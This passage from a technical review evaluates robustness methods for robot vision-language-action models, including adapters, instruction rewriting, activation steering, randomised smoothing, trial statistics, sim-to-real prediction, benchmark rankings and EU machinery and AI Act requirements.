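Adapters raised retention under depth corruption from 0.62 to 0.89 and required training about 4% of the model's parameters. When colour images were corrupted, success with adapters fell to between 14% and 30%, depending on the corruption. ETPNav had handled poor colour images far better without adapters, so the adapters almost certainly did harm. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to an incompatibility with the colour encoder. If so, the problem lies in this particular combination rather than in adapters generally.

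Augmentation did worst when depth readings were missing. ETPNav's success rate was then 25% with augmentation that kept one corruption for the whole episode, compared with 54% with adapters and 66% with distillation. With random depth noise, augmentation did best at 59%, followed by adapters at 55% and distillation at 42%. Training and testing used the same kinds of corruption, so these results are not evidence that the methods transfer to new kinds.

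The fourth remedy rewrites the navigation agent's directions without changing the agent itself. A version of LLaMA 3.2, fine-tuned for the task, removes suspicious text and puts the directions into the style of the agent's training data. It raised retention under changed instructions by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. OpenAI's o3, prompted without extra training, raised it by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20. o3 was better at undoing changes of style, while the LLaMA model was better at removing malicious text. The rewriter runs once per episode, so the delay is negligible, but it can't restore a turn that masking has deleted, and a bad rewrite could mislead an agent that would have interpreted the original correctly.

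In the small laboratory trial, augmentation cut ETPNav's route from 50 to 42 steps in low light and from 52 to 46 under black-out. With rewritten directions, Uni-NaVid took 33 steps instead of 55, and ETPNav reached a goal it had previously missed.

### Removing distractions from the image

BYOVLA works with an unmodified policy. It changes parts of the camera image to find out which regions affect the policy's action, uses a VLM to decide which of those regions are irrelevant to the task, and paints over them. In tests on real robots, Hancock and colleagues found that distracting objects and backgrounds lowered success by up to 40%, and that BYOVLA recovered nearly all of that loss.

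In Guo and colleagues' tests on π0, BYOVLA raised success by an average of 4.0 points across six kinds of image corruption. Almost all of this came from dead pixels, where success rose by 22.3 points. The average gain on the other five was 0.3 points, and BYOVLA lowered success when colours were changed or images were shifted. It had no measurable effect on other kinds of perturbation. These tests were a poor match for the method's purpose, however, because extra objects barely affected π0 even without it.

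BYOVLA's speed is a more serious obstacle. RobustVLA was 50.6 times as fast, which implies that BYOVLA took about nine minutes per episode. Such a delay could be acceptable before a robot starts to move, but not while it is reaching for something.

### Steering a model's internal state

Jung and colleagues try to undo changed answers inside a VLM while it writes. Their method, FlipDir, starts with pairs of images, one original and one slightly changed version that flips the answer. It records how the hidden state differs within each pair and extracts the eight directions that account for most of the difference. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, FlipDir replaces a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ with

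$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\, U U^{\top} \mathbf{h},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the state along those directions to remove. It starts doing this when the margin between the two most likely next tokens falls below 0.3 and stops when the margin exceeds 0.7.

Across 18 combinations of model, dataset and image change, FlipDir restored 44% to 67% of the flipped answers. It also changed 6% to 30% of the model's answers to clean images. Both ranges measure agreement with the model's original answers, which may be wrong, so they don't show whether FlipDir made the model more accurate.

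FlipDir restores some flipped answers but alters some that hadn't flipped, so its net benefit depends on how common flips are. On robot scenes with changed exposure, it restored 67.3% of Qwen3-VL-8B's flipped answers and kept 93.2% of those that hadn't flipped. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 changed images flipped the answer, FlipDir would restore about 34 answers and alter about 65 others. It would restore more answers than it altered only if more than about 9% of images caused flips. FlipDir would probably do better in ordinary use than on this test set, which seems to consist of images on which some small change had already flipped the answer.

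FlipDir adds about 8% to the computation needed to generate an answer. It can't be used with closed commercial models because it requires access to the model's internal states. It also needs separate calibration for each model, dataset and kind of image change. Directions from another dataset or image change worked nearly as well, lowering the combined score by 0.1 to 6.8 points, but Jung and colleagues still tuned the layer and the strength $\alpha$ for the new setting. They tested answers about robot scenes, not a robot's movements.

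### Failure detectors

A failure detector triggers a stop, a question to the user or a new plan instead of changing the model's output. The margin that switches FlipDir on could serve as a detector, but low margins are common even in answers that don't change. Confidence isn't reliable either, since it can stay high when glare makes a model less accurate.

A robot's behaviour may be a better signal of failure. When the policies tested on the SO-101 arm failed, they usually repeated movements without making progress, so software that detects repetition might catch most of those failures. It would catch them late, and a tester would also have to check how often successful episodes contain the same repetition.

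False alarms add up over an episode just as errors do. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm before each of 100 actions would interrupt 63% of clean episodes. Running it only once per chunk of ten actions would reduce that to about 10%.

### Voting and certified guarantees

Another run-time method gives the model several perturbed copies of an input and takes the most common answer. In the shift tests by Wani and colleagues, the model's answer for affected images changed in about three of eight shifted copies, so a vote over the eight would often return the original answer. Voting would hardly improve accuracy, because the shifts corrected almost as many answers as they made wrong. It would also require eight runs of the model instead of one.

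Voting works better for a planner that chooses among a few steps than for a policy that outputs movements. If half of the copies lead the gripper to the left of a bowl and half to the right, the average movement takes the gripper straight into the bowl.

With random noise and enough copies, voting can come with a mathematical guarantee. This technique, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel and returns the most common answer, as *SafeMed-R1* (2025) does for questions about medical images. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises what Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved about it in 2019: if one answer is common enough under the noise, no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the vote. If that answer has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$, this certified radius is at least

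$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences.

The guarantee covers every change within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the radius is only about 0.58 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$. Brightening every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image by one level out of 255 is a change of size 1.52, well outside that radius. Moving the camera or shifting the image usually changes the pixels far more. The guarantee doesn't apply to reworded instructions, because they don't change the pixels.

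The model must also work under the added noise. In Guo and colleagues' tests, noise that was only slightly stronger cut π0's success rate to 51.4% and OpenVLA's to 0.8%, so both models would need training on noisy images first.

Certification takes many runs. To establish with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99, a tester needs the model to give the same answer on nearly 700 noisy copies of the input. If the tester uses only 50 copies and the answers all agree, the radius shrinks to about 0.28. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual can suffice with little loss. The paper also extends the method to models that write free text by sorting each response into a fixed category, such as a command for a service robot. The guarantee then depends on a known upper limit on the sorting error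 rate.

A guarantee for one answer is hard to extend to a whole episode. As *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, certifying each action separately requires new noisy samples at every step. At 700 samples per action, an episode of 100 actions would need 70,000 runs of the model. If each certificate had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong certificate could approach 10%. If a single action has no certificate, the guarantee no longer covers the rest of the episode, because the robot may see different images from that point on.

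*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that runs whole episodes with noise in every observation and calculates a lower limit on the expected total reward under perturbation, rather than certifying individual actions. If the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, this is a lower limit on the success rate. The guarantee holds up to a fixed combined size (ℓ2 norm) of all the changes in an episode, so if they are spread evenly over 100 images, each image can change by only a tenth of that size. Each task would need hundreds or thousands of noisy episodes, too many to run on a real arm in practice, so the episodes would have to come from a simulator and the guarantee would cover only the simulated robot.

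## What tests can show before a robot is deployed

Most buyers will have to rely on trial runs rather than mathematical guarantees, and a short trial rules out surprisingly little. Suppose a robot fails each job with probability $p$, independently of the other jobs. The chance that it completes $n$ jobs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After a flawless trial, a tester can reject, at 95% confidence, every failure rate that would have made such a result less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is

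$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The table gives this limit for several trials, including two with one failure.

| Trials | Failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on the task. A robot that does 50 jobs a day at that rate would fail at least once on about 40% of days, which may be acceptable for folding towels but not for carrying boiling water.

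Published robot trials often include no more attempts than the first rows of the table. Yu and Qiu gave each policy 20 attempts at each task on their SO-101 arm. π0.5 moved a pen from left to right in 19 of them, so its true failure rate on that task could be as high as 21.6%. π0.5 succeeded at packing snacks 11 times, and Wall-X 6 times. Two equally good policies would differ by five or more successes about 15% of the time.

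The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the robot's future jobs. Fetching the same mug from the same spot 300 times tests only one situation. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, π0.5's average success on clean LIBERO tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.22 percentage points across three complete runs of 2,000 episodes each. Those runs all used the same set of scenes, so the figure doesn't show how much success would vary in other scenes.

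### Matching the test to the site

If condition $i$ occurs in a share $w_i$ of the robot's jobs and the robot fails in a share $f_i$ of those, its overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_i w_i f_i.$$

A benchmark average depends on how much weight the benchmark gives each type of perturbation, and different weights can reverse the ranking of two models. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 64.4% of LIBERO-Plus episodes with a moved camera, compared with 44.7% for FastWAM. With a new starting pose, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 38.4% and FastWAM in 72.0%. Both scored between 94% and 95% under new lighting.

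If half the jobs at a site involved new lighting and the other half a moved camera, GR00T would succeed in about 80% of them and FastWAM in 69%. If unusual starting poses replaced the moved camera, GR00T would succeed in 67% and FastWAM in 83%.

The changes in a test also have to be as strong as those expected at the site, but LIBERO-Plus combines slight and very large camera shifts in one score. Published scores for the same model can differ. FastWAM scored 44.7% under the benchmark's camera changes in one result and 16.4% in an earlier one, so a buyer should test the exact version it plans to use.

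A random sample of jobs will contain few examples of rare conditions. If glare affects 2% of jobs, 300 randomly chosen trials will include about six with glare. Even if all six succeed, the true failure rate in glare could still be 39%. Testers therefore need separate trials for any rare condition in which a failure would be dangerous. They also need some trials that combine conditions, because OpenVLA-OFT did worse under pairs of perturbations than expected from its results under each perturbation alone.

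### How well simulation predicts hardware

Simulators can run far more trials than a laboratory can. An evaluation on Colosseum V2, the benchmark by Morgan and colleagues, can run 200 episodes for each combination of task and perturbation in less than half a day.

To find out how well such results carry over, they rebuilt five of the single-arm tasks with a real arm, including lifting a cube and taking a soda can out of a cabinet. They trained the small policy ACT on 60 demonstrations per task. Then they tested it with nothing changed, with a different object size, with new colours for the object, background, table or light, and with no instruction. They ran 20 trials for each of the 35 combinations of task and condition, 700 in total.

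Simulated success accounted for about half of the variation in real success ($R^2 = 0.49$). With both rates in percent, the best-fitting line was

$$S_{\text{sim}} = 0.86\,S_{\text{real}} + 15.1.$$

A task that worked 50% of the time on the real arm would thus be expected to work about 58% of the time in simulation. But a buyer needs to predict hardware results from simulation, and this line does the reverse. If it is an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope in the other direction is $0.49/0.86 \approx 0.57$, so a policy that scores 10 points higher in simulation would be expected to score only about 6 points higher on the arm.

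Simulation better predicted how much of its performance on unperturbed inputs the policy would retain under each perturbation. Retention in simulation and on hardware differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a harmless change from a disastrous one, but not 95% retention from 85%.

Some of the mismatch comes from the small number of hardware trials, since a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points after 20 trials. But the test was fairly easy for the simulator because it left out moved cameras and new object positions, and ACT barely reacts when the instruction is missing. Morgan and colleagues also acknowledge that they validated only one policy, and it wasn't a VLA.

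In Yu and Qiu's tests on a real SO-101 arm, success depended heavily on the task. π0.5 succeeded in 95% of attempts at moving a pen but only 10% of attempts at sorting blocks by colour. Its average over four tasks was 56.3%, compared with 96.5% on clean simulated LIBERO tasks in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. Differences in tasks and training data explain part of this gap, and Yu and Qiu ran no simulated tests, so it doesn't measure the simulator's error. But a clean simulated test may miss failures caused by the real arm's loose joints, delayed control and imperfect camera calibration.

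For navigation, NavTrust's few laboratory runs are too small a sample to show how well its simulated results carry over.

### Why one robustness score misleads

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* tested six models under visual and physical changes with LIBERO-Plus, and with reworded instructions from both LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para. It contains no industrial tasks; its name refers to the companies that released several of the models. The table gives success rates in percent.

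| Model | Six non-language changes, average | Moved camera | Rewording, LIBERO-Plus | Rewording, LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 86.0 | 71.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 80.5 | 72.7 | 89.1 | 70.5 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 78.8 | 57.0 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 75.1 | 64.4 | 83.9 | 74.3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 73.9 | 40.2 | 89.0 | 75.7 |
| FastWAM | 70.7 | 44.7 | 67.0 | 51.2 |

π0.5 was the most robust to non-language changes but came fourth on LIBERO-Para. The rank correlation between those two columns is 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order. Clean scores were no guide to visual robustness either, with a rank correlation of −0.37.

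Combining the results into one score would hide differences that matter to a buyer. The average of the non-language and LIBERO-Para scores is about 75 for each of Cosmos Policy, GR00T N1.7 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0, but with a moved camera they succeeded in 72.7%, 64.4% and 40.2% of episodes, respectively.

The two rewording tests don't agree well enough to replace each other. Cosmos Policy came second on one and fifth on the other, and scores averaged 13.5 points lower on LIBERO-Para. One likely reason is that LIBERO-Para uses only the Goal tasks, in which the robot can't tell from the scene what it should do.

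With only six models, these correlations are very imprecise. The correlation between the two rewording tests is 0.60, but it would be 0.77 if Cosmos Policy and Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which are 0.05 points apart on LIBERO-Plus, swapped places there. Only the tests of π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM fully met the benchmark's standard for a faithful reproduction. Even among those three, π0.5 was best on non-language changes and GR00T N1.7 was best on LIBERO-Para. The results show that a buyer choosing among these models needs tests of both visual and language robustness, but not that the two are unrelated in general.

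### Safeguards around the model

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* warns against using its scores as a safety certificate. The scores don't measure how hard the robot hits something, how close people are, or whether the robot can recover from a real fault. An operator can reduce some of these risks without changing the model.

A rigid camera mount and a check of the camera's aim before each shift keep the images close to those in training. The six models averaged 58.3% success when the camera was moved and 95.4% under new lighting, so a rigid mount will probably help more than better lamps. This evidence is indirect, because the benchmark didn't compare rigid and loose mounts.

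Test results also support fixed command phrasing. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, paraphrasing commands reduced performance by 15.7 to 45.4 percentage points. A menu of approved commands would avoid this loss if it used the wording from the robot's training, but users could no longer ask in their own words.

Extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Two colour cameras in a dark room both return dark images, but darkness doesn't affect joint sensors or a laser scanner. Some measurements support adding sensors. A wrist camera made OpenVLA-OFT far less sensitive to changes in the outside camera, and Wang, Li and Xu used joint sensors to detect adversarial patches.

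A separate collision-avoidance layer checks each movement against measured distances and can slow, divert or stop the robot. It should have its own sensors, because a fault in a shared camera could disable both the layer and the model. In the tests by Guerrier and colleagues, the tracked robot Bunker had no such layer and collided in 25 of 55 trials on the corridor and office routes. The other robot, Spot, had a built-in controller that prevented collisions. The robots took different routes, so the trials don't measure how much of the difference was due to the controller.

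Preventing collisions didn't make the navigation models reliable, because Spot still overshot its goal, got stuck or ended up at the wrong door.

A safety layer that stops a robot when it moves dangerously can't detect an error that involves no such movement. Suppose a nurse asks for one medicine and the robot picks up another because of glare on a label. The arm moves slowly, touches nobody and delivers the box undamaged, so its distance, speed and force sensors register nothing unusual. Catching this error requires checking the object itself, for example with a barcode reader that compares the box with the prescription. Stopping can also be the wrong response, for instance when the robot is supporting a patient.

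Asking a person to confirm a risky action could catch some of these mistakes, but none of these robot studies measured how many. The person needs to see the evidence, not just the model's conclusion, because a robot that has confused two boxes will ask for permission to hand over the right medicine while holding the wrong one. If the robot asks too often, people may start to approve without looking. A failure detector could limit the questions to doubtful cases, though it would miss mistakes that the model makes with confidence.

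A model update can invalidate earlier tests. In LIBERO-Para, one version of π0.5 succeeded with 71.4% of paraphrased instructions and another with 39.1%. The versions differed in which parts of the model the researchers had trained. The argument for retesting is based on differences like this one rather than on a trial showing that retesting prevents accidents.

Retesting takes many runs if the goal is to detect a small drop in performance. A tester needs about 435 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 95% to 90%. A simulator can complete these runs overnight and reveal any large new weakness, so testers can reserve the real robot for the tasks where a failure would be most dangerous.

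### What European law requires

Two European Union laws deal with robustness, but as of December 2026 their main requirements don't yet apply to robots. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attacks, including inputs designed to make the model fail. The article doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a required number of trials.

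The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers powered machines with moving parts, including most factory arms and warehouse robots. Their control systems must withstand expected stresses and outside influences, and a fault in the hardware or software must not create a hazard. Autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, although a robot that delivers the wrong medicine might well meet this requirement.

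These requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from a maker of safety equipment. Until then, the older Machinery Directive applies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. It also exempted AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine from direct application of the Act's Article 15. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The table shows the resulting dates.

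| What the rules cover | Source of the robustness requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery in general | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as a patrol robot that identifies people by face | Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in certain other products, such as surgical robots | Article 15 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Requirements still to be added to the Machinery Regulation | by 2 August 2028 |

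An AI model in a robot can qualify as high-risk if it has a safety function. Under the 2026 amendment, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as with software that stops a robot's arm when somebody comes near. The amendment excludes mere automation and convenience, so a model that only fetches cups has no safety function, although the law could still classify it as high-risk on other grounds.

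According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, as well as machines with such systems built in. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before it goes on sale, as many VLAs do.

Several kinds of robot fall outside the Machinery Regulation. It excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories or for military or police purposes, and motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle rules. It also excludes household appliances that the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover, which may include some home robots.

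The law doesn't require a full retest after every software update. Under the Machinery Regulation, an update is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs further protective measures. Many routine model updates would not meet all three conditions. But machines sold from 20 January 2027 must record evidence of every intervention in the software they need to operate safely, including authorised ones, according to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, a Spanish trade article. Operators could use those records to see which updates came after the last test.
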